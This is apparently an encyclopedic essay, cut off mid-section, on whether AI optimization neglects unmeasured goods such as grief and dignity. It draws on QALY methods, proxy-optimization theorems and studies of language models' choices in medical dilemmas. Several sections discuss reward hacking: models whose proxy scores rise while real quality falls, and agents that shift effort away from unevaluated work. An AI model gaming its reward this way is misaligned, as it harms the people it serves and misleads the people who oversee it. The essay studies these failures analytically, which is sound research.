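# Do optimizing AI systems neglect the parts of human welfare that are hard to measure?

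## What it means to neglect a good that has no number

Optimizing means searching for whatever makes a number as large or as small as possible. Much of today's AI does this at some stage, either because developers train a system to score well on a measure or because an organisation tells it to raise one. The measure stands in for something people want, such as patients recovering or pupils learning, but it rarely covers all of it. Grief, relationships and dignity matter a great deal to most people but are seldom included in these measures. Computer scientists, health economists and moral philosophers have all asked whether decisions made this way give such things too little weight, mostly without reading each other's work.

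An *unmeasured good* is something that makes lives go better or worse but has no number in the objective or analysis that guides a decision. A *proxy objective* is a measurable quantity that a system learns or is told to maximize in place of what people care about. For example, a tutoring company that wants children to learn might train its software to raise test scores. The scores are the proxy objective, and a child's pleasure in reading is an unmeasured good.

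### How an AI system comes to weigh consequences

It can happen in training, through a prompt, or through the job someone gives the system.

In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system produces an output, a program or a second model gives it a score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal parameters to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. This cycle repeats a very large number of times. Anything outside the reward affects the result only by accident. Training makes considerate answers more common if they happen to score well and gradually makes them rarer if they score slightly lower, even if nobody mentions costs or benefits.

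A prompt works differently because it changes only the form of the model's answer and leaves its parameters as they are. For example, a hospital manager might ask a language model to list the consequences of closing a ward, give each a weight and compare the totals, which is the simplest form of *cost-benefit reasoning*. A model trained on thousands of accounts of bereavement may list grief without being asked, or it may leave it out because grief has no obvious unit.

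Agents are systems that take many actions on their own, such as sending messages or editing records. An operator often gives an agent a *target*, a number to reach, like revenue or completed cases. Suppose a benefits office tells its agent to close 400 cases a week. A widow who needs forty minutes of patient explanation counts as one case, the same as a change of address.

Evidence about one of these routes may not apply to the others. For example, a model that mentions grief when a manager asks for advice might still rush the widow through her call.

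### The arithmetic of costs, benefits and health

Governments and health services have done this kind of weighing formally for decades. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, describes cost-benefit analysis as estimating the main social costs and benefits of each option in money, discounting future amounts, and subtracting the costs from the benefits. An option with discounted benefits of £12 million and discounted costs of £9 million has a net value of £3 million. When benefits can't be expressed in money, the guidance uses cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares costs in pounds with benefits in some other unit. In medicine, the analyst usually divides the extra cost by the extra health. A treatment that costs £300,000 more than the existing one and yields 20 more units of health costs £15,000 per extra unit.

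That unit is very often the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. To calculate QALYs, an analyst multiplies the time a person spends in each state of health by a *utility weight* for that state, then adds up the results (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*). Full health has a weight of 1 and being dead a weight of 0. People judge some states to be worse than death, and these have weights below 0. Someone who lives four years at a weight of 0.75 and then two at 0.5 has (4 × 0.75) + (2 × 0.5) = 4 QALYs. The gain from a treatment is the total with it minus the total without it.

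The weights come from asking people to make trades. If a respondent considers ten years with some condition just as good as eight years in full health, the weight for that condition is 0.8. These interviews are slow, so analysts mostly use short questionnaires. Patients tick boxes to describe their health, and analysts convert the answers into a weight using a survey of the general public. The standard questionnaire is the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. *The Paradigm Shift From Patient to Health Consumer* (van den Broek-Altenburg and Atherly, 2025) traces it to a five-country group in the late 1980s. By convention, a QALY counts the same whoever gains it, so analysts can add up gains across a population. Despite this convention, people have long disputed whether the measure undervalues disabled people.

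A good with no number in an analysis can still have weight in the decision. Critics have called the QALY too reductive for nearly as long as it has existed. Turner and colleagues accept the point but reply that no single measure could capture everything, and that an evaluation can report the rest separately. The Green Book similarly requires officials to consider "unmonetisable" effects alongside those with a monetary value, and the government does not choose projects on benefit-cost ratios alone.

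### How a good goes missing

The simplest way to neglect a good is not to record it. In England the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to fund, and its methods manual has no guidance on the effects of bereavement. The 2026 review *Approaches used to model patient and carer health-related quality of life* covered 111 uses of rare-disease treatments that NICE appraised between 2011 and 2023. In 34 of them, NICE took some account in its final decision of the health of *carers*, the relatives and friends who look after a patient without pay. The final model included a figure for bereavement in 3.

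Sometimes a company offers such a figure and the committee rejects it. *Uncertainties in evaluating the health-related quality of life and disease burden* (Looby, Dymond and colleagues, 2024) describes an appraisal in which the manufacturer tried adding parents' loss after the death of a child, which lowered the estimated cost per QALY from £36,360 to £33,201. The committee thought it wrong to include the figure without data specific to the disease. This is a respectable reason, but it meant the calculation gave no weight to the parents' grief.

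Relationships are left out in much the same way. Floredin, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the feasibility of use and content validity of ICECAP-CPM*, note that economic evaluations often overlook everyone except the patient, and that some include carers but nobody else, which leaves out a brother or close friend who isn't a carer. The EQ-5D has no question about dignity, so a dying man whom nurses wash behind a drawn curtain can tick the same boxes as one whom they wash in view of the ward.

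A questionnaire can also include a good but measure it too coarsely for it to affect the score much. Pennington, Hernández Alava and Strong (2024), in *How Does Bereavement Affect the Health-Related Quality of Life of Household Members*, used twelve annual waves of a large UK household survey to compare people who lost someone they lived with, most often a spouse or partner, with people who did not. They measured health with the SF-6D, a questionnaire that serves the same purpose as the EQ-5D. In the first year after the death, carers' scores fell by about 0.028 and those of other household members by about 0.038. Over a full year, that equals losing between ten days and two weeks of healthy life. By around the third year, bereaved people's scores were similar to everyone else's.

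The average effect on health may be that size. But Pennington and colleagues point out that an annual survey can miss a sharper fall in the first weeks, and that a measure with more emphasis on mental health might detect a bigger loss.

Adding a question about the missing good does not always help. The ICECAP-SCM, a questionnaire for people near the end of life, has one question on dignity and one on love and affection, each with four possible answers. In *Psychometric properties of the ICECAP-SCM capability-wellbeing measure in specialist palliative care units*, Saly, Simon and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 228 patients in Austrian hospitals and found that 85% had chosen the top level for dignity and 76% for love and affection. A ward that became noticeably kinder would have almost no room to improve its score. The high scores may be partly accurate, rather than the result of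 a coarse scale, because these were specialist units, where one would hope patients are treated well, and staff did not enrol people who were too unwell or distressed. We can't tell from the answers alone how much each explanation contributes.

Some philosophers hold that certain goods are *incommensurable*, meaning that they cannot be compared on one common scale of value. If they are right, no questionnaire, however detailed, could place these goods on such a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example from Joseph Raz. Someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, and you are indignant. On Raz's view, this is because refusing to put companionship and money on a scale is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship, not because companionship is worth more than the money. Other philosophers, including Ruth Chang,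 think that very different goods can still be compared.

The right response depends on which of these has happened. An analyst can add a missing good to the record or replace an imprecise questionnaire with a better one, but if Raz is right about companionship, either change would give it a number it should not have.

### When a low weight is neglect

*Neglect* means giving a good less weight than the people affected, or informed people deciding on their behalf, would give it. Both weights can be estimated, at least roughly.

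Take an invented case. A hospital has to choose ward rules for a winter of infections, and the two options cost the same. Option A bars visitors and yields 100 QALYs. Option B yields 90 QALYs, because visitors bring in some infections, and lets families be with dying relatives. The families' presence has no number in the analysis. Whoever chooses A has still put a ceiling on it: the choice implies that their presence is worth less than 10 QALYs. (At exactly 10 the options tie.)

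If 200 patients die on these wards over the winter, the ceiling is 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05 QALYs per death, or about 18 days of healthy life. With 2,000 deaths, it would be under two days.

Researchers could check this by asking bereaved relatives, or members of the public who understand both options, how much healthy life they would give up so that a family could be at the bedside. Choosing A neglects the families if the typical answer is two months, but not if it is a week, even though the analysis never mentions families. A missing or small number is therefore weak evidence of neglect. Pennington and colleagues recommend leaving bereavement out of economic evaluations because everyone dies eventually, so a life-extending treatment changes when a family grieves, not whether it does, and the measured difference between the options is negligible.

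A good can be neglected even when it has a number. Suppose the hospital's analyst uses the SF-6D result for the missing value, rounded up to 0.04 QALYs for the first year of bereavement, and counts one relative per death. Even if being at the bedside prevented all of that year's grief, the gain would be 200 × 0.04 = 8 QALYs, and A would still win. If the analyst counts two relatives per death, the gain is 16 QALYs and B wins, so the result depends on who is counted. The figure also covers only the survivors' later health and leaves out any benefit to the dying person, who may have wanted company.

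The people affected do not all want the same thing, which complicates the test. They include the patients who would catch an infection under option B, and those patients have every reason to prefer A. Turner and colleagues describe a related, unsettled argument in health economics over whether patients or the general public should set utility weights. People who become paraplegic often adapt more than outsiders expect, so the two groups give different answers. Where such groups disagree, the test gives a range of weights, and a charge of neglect is secure only if the implied weight is below the whole range.

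The other complication is that a single choice only sets a limit on the weight. Finding the weight requires varying the number of QALYs at stake. A decision-maker who bars visitors to gain 10 QALYs but admits them when only 4 are at stake values their presence at somewhere between 4 and 10 QALYs. Officials following the Green Book are meant to calculate something similar, a "switching value", which is the value a key assumption would have to reach before an option stopped being value for money. The exercise is laborious with human committees but takes little effort with a language model, since a researcher can pose the same dilemma hundreds of times with different numbers of QALYs and see where the answer changes, provided the answers are consistent enough to change at a clear point.

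British hospitals faced a real version of this choice during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the chair's statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report* (2026), visiting restrictions had exceptions for patients at the end of life, but hospitals did not always allow those visits, and some patients died without their families. The chair describes this as a horrific experience for relatives and also mentions the "difficult balance" with preventing infection. The distress is strong evidence that the rules took away something important. Establishing neglect in the sense used here would also require an estimate of the illness and death that the restrictions prevented.

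Someone who agrees with Raz will object to the whole procedure, arguing that a hospital can choose A without putting a number on being present at a deathbed. That may well be true of the managers' thinking, but the implied weight describes only the pattern of their choices, and those choices determine who can be with a dying patient.

### The main answers

Some argue that AI systems will neglect unmeasured goods more or less by construction, because a system that pushes hard on an incomplete objective sacrifices whatever the objective omits. This has been proved under stated assumptions. Others expect much less trouble from language models, which learned from human writing, so grief and dignity affect their decisions even when no one lists them. Some philosophers think such goods have no place on a scale, so weighing them at all is a mistake. Another view is that the same model may treat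 these goods properly in open conversation but neglect them when told to compare totals or hit a target. Still others conclude from the history of the QALY that the neglect is real but can be partly fixed, either by improving the measure or by limiting which decisions it is used for.

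## The view that incomplete objectives produce neglect

Economists developed the core of this argument about human employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and could reward it. One example was a dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking, and practice in speaking and writing, and to drill the narrow skills in the tests instead.

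In their model a worker divides effort among several tasks. Take a school that can measure test preparation perfectly and can't measure the rest of teaching at all. The best bonus for each extra unit of test preparation is then

B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the school of that extra unit, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured teaching, and d is the amount of unmeasured teaching that the extra preparation displaces. With invented figures, suppose an hour of preparation is worth £10 to the school and an hour of open discussion £16. If each hour of preparation displaces half an hour of discussion, the best bonus is 10 − 8 = £2. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −£6, and the school should not reward test scores at all. But d can also be negative, because some tasks make others easier. At d = −0.25 the best bonus is £14, which is more than the preparation is worth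 by itself.

Home repairs are a starker case. A homeowner could easily pay a contractor extra for finishing on time, but courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless if the contractor neglects these entirely, and that any attention given to punctuality is taken from them. Under those assumptions, even the smallest bonus for punctuality would draw all the contractor's attention to it, so the best contract is a flat fee.

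The flat fee works because people do some good work without a bonus. A developer who trains a system purely on reward can't use the homeowner's solution, because the system learns nothing without reward.

### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem for AI. It represents the world as a list of attributes, all of which people want more of. Each attribute has a minimum level, and all of them draw on a shared resource, so people can't have unlimited amounts of everything. A designer gives the system a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

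Their example is a service that recommends articles or videos. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Only the first two go into the proxy, because they are easier to measure. The four amounts share a limit: their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximizes the proxy ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement, and no diversity or well-being. That total is about 29% lower than the best one.

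Theorem 1 generalizes this. If the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If an omitted attribute were above that value, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

The proof holds regardless of how much people value the missing attribute or how few resources it takes to provide. For example, drawing a curtain around a patient takes a few seconds, and in the model those seconds eventually go to something the objective includes.

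Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be a bad outcome, since the gains in the named attributes could be worth more than the losses. Theorem 2 shows that it is bad under a condition called compactness, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Given compactness, maximizing the proxy eventually takes welfare below any given level, however low, if the floor of an unnamed attribute is low enough. Without compactness, the guarantee fails. Compactness is ensured if there are diminishing returns, meaning each further unit of an attribute adds less welfare for the resources it uses, and if the way the attributes combine meets some technical restrictions.

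### Early gains and later losses

A hypothetical home-care agency has 100 staff hours a day. Staff spend *a* hours on logged tasks, such as washing clients and giving them medicine, and *b* hours on conversation, which the agency doesn't log. The clients' true welfare is √*a* + √*b*, so both kinds of hour matter equally and have diminishing returns. The agency starts with too few hours on logged tasks, at *a* = 20, and installs scheduling software whose only objective is to raise *a*.

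| Logged hours (a) | Conversation hours (b) | Welfare (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Suppose the agency runs a trial and stops it at 50 logged hours. Clients have been getting their medicine on time and welfare has risen along with the measure, so a careful evaluator would recommend continuing. Between 50 and 80 hours, welfare falls but is still higher than before the agency used the software, so a before-and-after comparison would still favour it. Welfare drops below its starting level only after 80 hours.

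Most of the damage then comes at the very end. Moving the last hour from conversation to logged tasks reduces welfare by 0.95 units, more than the 0.73 gained over the first thirty hours. The drop is this steep because the square root makes the first hour of conversation the most valuable. A flatter curve would make the decline gentler, but the software would still go to a = 100.

Theorem 2 does not cover this case because it applies only when welfare can fall without limit. Conversation can't go below zero hours, so a fully staffed agency never does worse than 10. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth raises this as a general problem. He objects that the theorem shows only that maximizing a proxy would be harmful if the lower limits were low enough, and they may not be. He also objects that compactness rules out any welfare measure with a worst possible value, although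 proxies can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Given Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy under this condition eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The agency meets the condition because its starting score is 13.4 and no arrangement without conversation scores above 10.

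This doesn't hold if the starting point is bad enough. If staff had been idle for 80 hours a day, with 4 hours spent on logged tasks and 16 on conversation, welfare would have started at 6, and software that eliminated conversation would have raised it to 10. Clients would be right to welcome the software, but they could still reasonably argue that it neglects conversation, because splitting the same hours equally between tasks and conversation would raise welfare to 14.1.

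The argument also requires less than the formulas suggest. Actual Balance needs only some ordering of states from worse to better, and Neth notes that the ordering need not rank every pair of states. Someone who agrees with Raz that companionship and money have no common scale can therefore accept Actual Balance, as long as they agree that a world with no companionship would be worse than the present one. Neth also applies the conclusion to cost-benefit analysis. He regards its metrics as proxies, so he thinks repeatedly choosing by them is often self-defeating in the long run.

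### Partial concern and wrong weights

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system responds only to its proxy. Wang and Huang (2026) relax this assumption in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among many dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. A number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and 1 − λ represents how far the agent acts on what people want. Wang and Huang prove that the overall result is always worse than the best achievable one, and that unevaluated dimensions never get more effort than they should. When every dimension responds to effort in the same way, the unevaluated ones get strictly less than they should.

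For the agency, the amount of neglect depends heavily on λ. If evaluated hours carry the same reward weight as their true value, λ = 0.1 leads to about 55 logged hours and 45 hours of conversation, and welfare stays at 14.1. At λ = 0.5, there are 80 logged hours and 20 hours of conversation. At λ = 0.9, only about one hour goes to conversation. Wang and Huang are right that some neglect is unavoidable in this model, but the amount ranges from trivial to almost total.

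Wang and Huang's other main claim, which they prove, is that the share of an agent's work covered by evaluation falls towards zero as the agent gains tools, unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. Each tool, such as a calendar, an email account or a payment system, adds at least one dimension of quality, meaning something that can go well or badly. Many pairs of tools add one too, because an agent can use one tool's output wrongly in another. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. An organisation that pays for five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 dimensions with 10 tools, but 500 of the 5,050 with 100 tools.

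Their conclusion that the severity of the problem grows "without bound" does not follow. In their own model, an agent with no evaluation spreads its effort correctly, because no score favours one dimension over another. With 100 equally important dimensions that have the same square-root returns, cutting coverage from 50 dimensions to one reduces the loss of welfare from about 5% to 0.5% at λ = 0.5, but raises it from 29% to 80% at λ = 0.99. More tools therefore make neglect worse when the score drives nearly everything the agent does, and can make it milder otherwise.

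To avoid neglecting qualities like kindness and tact, evaluators could give each piece of work one overall mark that covers them along with everything else. Wang and Huang object that a single number compresses all the dimensions into one and so loses the most information. But a mark that added everything up with the right weights would cause no distortion, however much detail it left out. Those weights are hard to get right in practice.

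*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how much can go wrong when an objective includes every attribute people care about and always counts more of each as better, but trades them off at the wrong rates. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the possible states are bounded, every state in which no attribute can rise without another falling is the result of maximizing some objective of this kind. This includes whichever of those states people like least. In their example, an AI system running a restaurant has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but still buys the cheapest ingredients and gives up satisfaction completely.

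The agency's software can neglect conversation even when the objective gives it substantial weight. Suppose the managers accept that conversation matters and change the objective to a + 0.9b, so that an hour of conversation counts for nine-tenths of a logged hour. The software still schedules 100 logged hours and no conversation, because each hour counts for slightly more as a logged one. The new objective includes conversation but leaves out the diminishing returns.

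Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but say that this does not make them likely. Some of their other constructions are quite artificial. One takes a correct account of human values and adds a narrow spike in value at the worst possible state. The resulting objective matches human values almost everywhere, yet a powerful optimizer would still pursue the worst state. Their model does not address which objectives real training tends to produce, so it leaves open whether training would produce anything like this one.

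### When a proxy stays harmless

People often summarize this argument as Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave it its familiar general form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

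Incomplete objectives do not always produce neglect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that overstates the true value of every output by the same amount. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so the top scorer is always the best choice. Errors that vary between outputs can produce steady improvement in true value, a rise followed by a fall, or an immediate decline. The result depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of output that optimization selects.

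*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out two cases in detail. It treats the proxy as the true goal plus an error, keeps only outcomes whose proxy score is above a threshold, and examines how the true goal's value in those outcomes changes as the threshold rises.

In the first case, the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error. Among the very highest scorers, the proxy's correlation with the goal falls toward zero, so the proxy is almost useless for judging which outcome is better. But the average value of the goal keeps rising as the threshold rises. If the goal has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated, raising the threshold by one point eventually raises that average by about 0.8 points. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

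In the second case, errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than enormous successes. If the agency's software sometimes records a ten-minute visit as ten hours, a manager who looks only at the most extreme scores will mostly find recording faults. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors also tend to accompany low true value, and the average true value of the top scorers falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. They call this the strong form of the law.

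So a proxy can leave things out and remain useful even when it is heavily optimized. But this result offers little reassurance about goods that compete for resources. It assumes that the two quantities jointly follow bell curves, in which case the average of one changes with the other along a straight line, and a proxy that helps at first keeps helping. For the agency, the relationship between the proxy and welfare is curved, because there are only 100 hours and conversation becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, so pushing the proxy further can eventually reduce welfare.

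The other way to keep a proxy harmless is to limit how far the system pursues it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause disaster unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they value. Their main theorem makes the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, although they also treat a version in which groups of similar outcomes share a value. They then prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which holds that under mild conditions, even when designers can convey very little information, a system optimizing some objective to some limited degree does better than one acting with no information. For the agency, this would mean stopping somewhere near 50 hours, though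 the theorem gives no method for finding that point.

### How far real systems meet the assumptions

The case for neglect needs goods that compete for resources, strong optimization and an objective that nobody corrects.

Measured and unmeasured tasks often compete wherever an agent controls people's time. In a benefits office with a weekly target for closed cases, the forty minutes a widow needs could be used to process several changes of address. But some tasks can be done together. A care worker can talk to a client while washing her, and may learn that she has stopped taking her tablets. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's negative d, where rewarding the measured task also helps the unmeasured one. Wang and Huang also accept that effort spent on evaluated qualities can benefit related, unevaluated ones, but they think this only weakens the distortion. Competition is weakest in written advice,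 where a sentence about grief takes up one line and there is little to gain from cutting it unless the reward favours brevity.

The second assumption fits some uses of AI much better than others. Training can apply strong optimization pressure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Gao and colleagues in which the gap between proxy and true reward grew predictably as optimization increased. It also describes models whose scores kept rising while their real quality got worse. Developers commonly limit this by penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. A manager who asks a model once to compare the costs and benefits of closing a ward applies almost no such pressure. The model may well give families too little weight, but Theorem 1 would not explain why.

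A target falls in between, because an agent told to reach 50 logged hours can stop when it gets there. In the agency's case, that would be ideal, but a target of 95 would leave clients worse off than before. The danger is that an operator will raise the target every quarter after seeing it met, which turns a series of limited requests into something close to maximization. Experiments with agents, covered in a later section, are a better guide than the theorems to what happens at the levels of pressure operators apply in practice. Neth notes that his own results concern the long run and don't show how quickly the harm arrives.

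The assumption that nobody corrects the objective is false for almost every commercial system, since developers revise objectives all the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves show that harm is no longer guaranteed if designers can keep updating the objective or hold steady the attributes it omits. However, the same survey reports that repeatedly retraining the reward on fresh human feedback slows the deterioration, but with a smaller gain each round.

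Correction also depends on someone noticing the harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns AI models for legal reasoning, proposes tracking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window. The correlation stays near 1 while the proxy works and falls towards zero or below as it fails. At the agency, this would give warning soon after 50 hours, long before clients were worse off than at the start. But it requires a running record of true welfare, and if the agency had one, it could have used that as the objective. For conversation, grief or dignity, managers mostly have complaints, resignations and their own impressions, which can reveal a collapse but probably not a slow decline from 14.1 to 13.4.

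Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that their system has "no inherent connection" to what people value beyond the proxy. This reasonably describes scheduling software that receives only the number of hours staff have logged. It is much less clearly true of a language model that learned from millions of pages in which people describe what they care about. If that learning guides the model's decisions, its λ could be well below 1. For the agency, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.1 would increase conversation from one hour a day to forty-five.

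## The view that language models already carry unmeasured values

Language models learn from human writing that includes condolence letters, nurses' memoirs and complaints to hospitals. A model may pick up some of the writers' concerns before anyone gives it a target.

### Values absorbed from text

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a detailed case for this view. Heylighen agrees that nobody can write a complete objective. Someone choosing a product considers its price, safety, reliability and looks, and the longer they think, the more criteria they add. People also rely on many criteria they couldn't put into words. In the Greek legend, King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and forgot that he also wanted to eat and to hug the people he loved.

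According to Heylighen, language models avoid this problem because nobody has to write the list. In the main stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of human-written text, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a good prediction. What people write depends on their values as well as their knowledge, so the model learns both. In Heylighen's example, a model is far more likely to continue the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with "morally wrong" than with "a type of motor sport". Later training on human feedback reinforces this tendency.

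Heylighen applies the same reasoning to plans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which ends up turning everything, including people, into paperclips. Heylighen replies that a language model asked to maximize paperclip production would propose machines and materials but never human flesh. The model builds a plan from steps that are plausible in context, rather than searching every possible action for the one that yields the most paperclips.

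If this is right, a key assumption of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof doesn't hold for language models. The proof assumes a system that makes every trade that raises its score, but a system that considers only plausible actions would never consider most of those trades. A language model asked for a rota that maximizes logged hours would probably still leave staff some time to talk to clients, because people who write rotas do.

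However, Heylighen expects that a model forced to maximize a single measure would exploit loopholes, and more so as the pressure increased. The argument therefore applies mainly to models that answer prompts. It offers little reassurance about a model trained heavily on a score, or about an agent with a target, which a later section covers.

Even with prompts, a lot depends on what kind of human writing the model is continuing. Grief appears in a plausible condolence letter but usually not in a plausible appraisal of a new drug, as NICE's record on bereavement suggests. A language model that has learned to write convincing appraisals may well have learned to leave grief out, because models learn people's habits of neglect from text along with their values.

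*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) raises a different doubt, concluding that models' sensitivity to moral context is shallow and comes more from prominent wording and imitation than from a deep grasp of values. Large models often overreact to particular phrases but barely change their judgement in cases where people change theirs substantially. Heylighen could answer that imitation is enough, since a client benefits from a conversation whatever process put it in the rota. But if a model's concern for grief depends on emotional wording, it could disappear when a manager presents the same ward closure as a table of costs.

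### Who gets the treatment

Several research groups have given language models medical dilemmas without telling them to maximize anything. If the models had a general drive to maximize health, their choices should show it.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 short cases. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 drafted the cases, and six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them. Each case ended with two defensible actions that favoured different principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's own decision), beneficence (improving the patient's health), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) or justice (sharing scarce resources fairly). The models were not told which principle each action favoured, and they answered with a single letter.

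A model with no preference among the principles would choose each one about half the time it was at stake. All 11 models chose justice most often, at rates from 57% for Qwen3-14B to 70% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. When autonomy conflicted with beneficence, they tended to choose autonomy. Neither result looks like health maximization. Within justice, the models most often chose to divide resources equally, and less often chose to give priority to the neediest patients.

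The label "equal division" is somewhat misleading, however. Zhao and colleagues define it to include whether a very expensive therapy, such as one costing $2 million a year, is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that refuses such a drug to one child therefore counts as favouring equality, but an analyst comparing costs per QALY might refuse it too. The study also didn't compare the models with people, so it can't show whether they gave any principle less weight than patients or doctors would.

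The choices also varied with who was deciding. Across three GPT models, the odds of choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times higher in cases decided by an individual than in cases decided by a committee. The cases differed in other ways, so the decision-maker may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is roughly what one would expect if the models had learned how committees write and how patients talk.

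*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compared models with people on a narrower question. Two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking that may have contributed to the illness. The options are to give the kidney to either patient or to decide at random. Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They took their human figures from an earlier study.

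| | People | Models with extended reasoning | Models without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful history | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

Most configurations nearly always decided at random. In a related set of cases, the models held patients about as responsible for their own behaviour as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But the models did not treat that responsibility as a reason to withhold a kidney from a drinker or smoker. They rated the unfairness of doing so at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while people rated it at 3.9.

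Something like respect for each patient's equal standing seems to guide these answers, though nobody had listed it as an objective. But the kidney cases are weak evidence against a drive to maximize health, because they hold the medical effects of the behaviour equal. Someone who cared only about total health would have no reason to prefer either patient and might toss a coin. A version about hip replacements is more informative because smoking complicates recovery, which is a medical reason to choose the non-smoker. On average, the models chose the non-smoker 23% of the time, compared with 16% in the kidney version. A few models accounted for most of the increase, and most models still decided at random.

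### When patients differ in several ways

Models behave quite differently when they have more details about the patients to compare. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. The models answered the same 14 questions as people in an earlier study, 60 times each.

The number of dependants is the closest thing to a relationship in any of these studies, and the models differed most clearly from people in how they treated it. When two patients differed only in their number of dependants, most people chose the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models agreed with people on that simple comparison, but not when age or drinking also differed, so they seem to have used dependants mostly as a tie-breaker.

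Dickerson and colleagues also used harder cases that earlier researchers had designed to divide opinion. They collected answers from 150 people and 30 responses per model to each question. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to how long each patient had waited. The models often did not let child dependants outweigh a patient's record of serious crimes, although people were willing to. Nobody had told the models to maximize life-years, so this result suggests they lean somewhat towards maximizing total health.

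When the earlier study allowed a coin toss, the models almost never chose it, whereas people did fairly regularly. This seems to contradict the other kidney study, by Hosseini and colleagues, where models usually randomized. Hosseini and colleagues repeated their question with the words "flip a coin" and the models still preferred to randomize, so the wording doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that the models randomized because the two patients differed only in past behaviour, which the models declined to act on, whereas the models in the earlier study could compare ages and dependants. If this is right, the models' commitment to equal treatment is narrower than it first appears, because it applies only when the patients don't differ in a way that the model treats as a legitimate reason to choose.

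Fairly little training can change how much weight a model gives to dependants. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, and afterwards the models chose the patient with fewer dependants much less often. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77% of people's remaining decisions, up from 58%. So a model can learn roughly how much people care about dependants, but training on general text had not taught these models to apply it.

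### Patients' wishes, sacrifice and rights

Doctors are informed people who decide on patients' behalf, so comparing models with them comes close to the test for neglect set out earlier. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models and 25 US physicians. One dilemma is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient leave. Each model answered every case ten times. Chandak and colleagues then estimated the weight each set of choices implied for the same four principles, with the weights totaling 100%.

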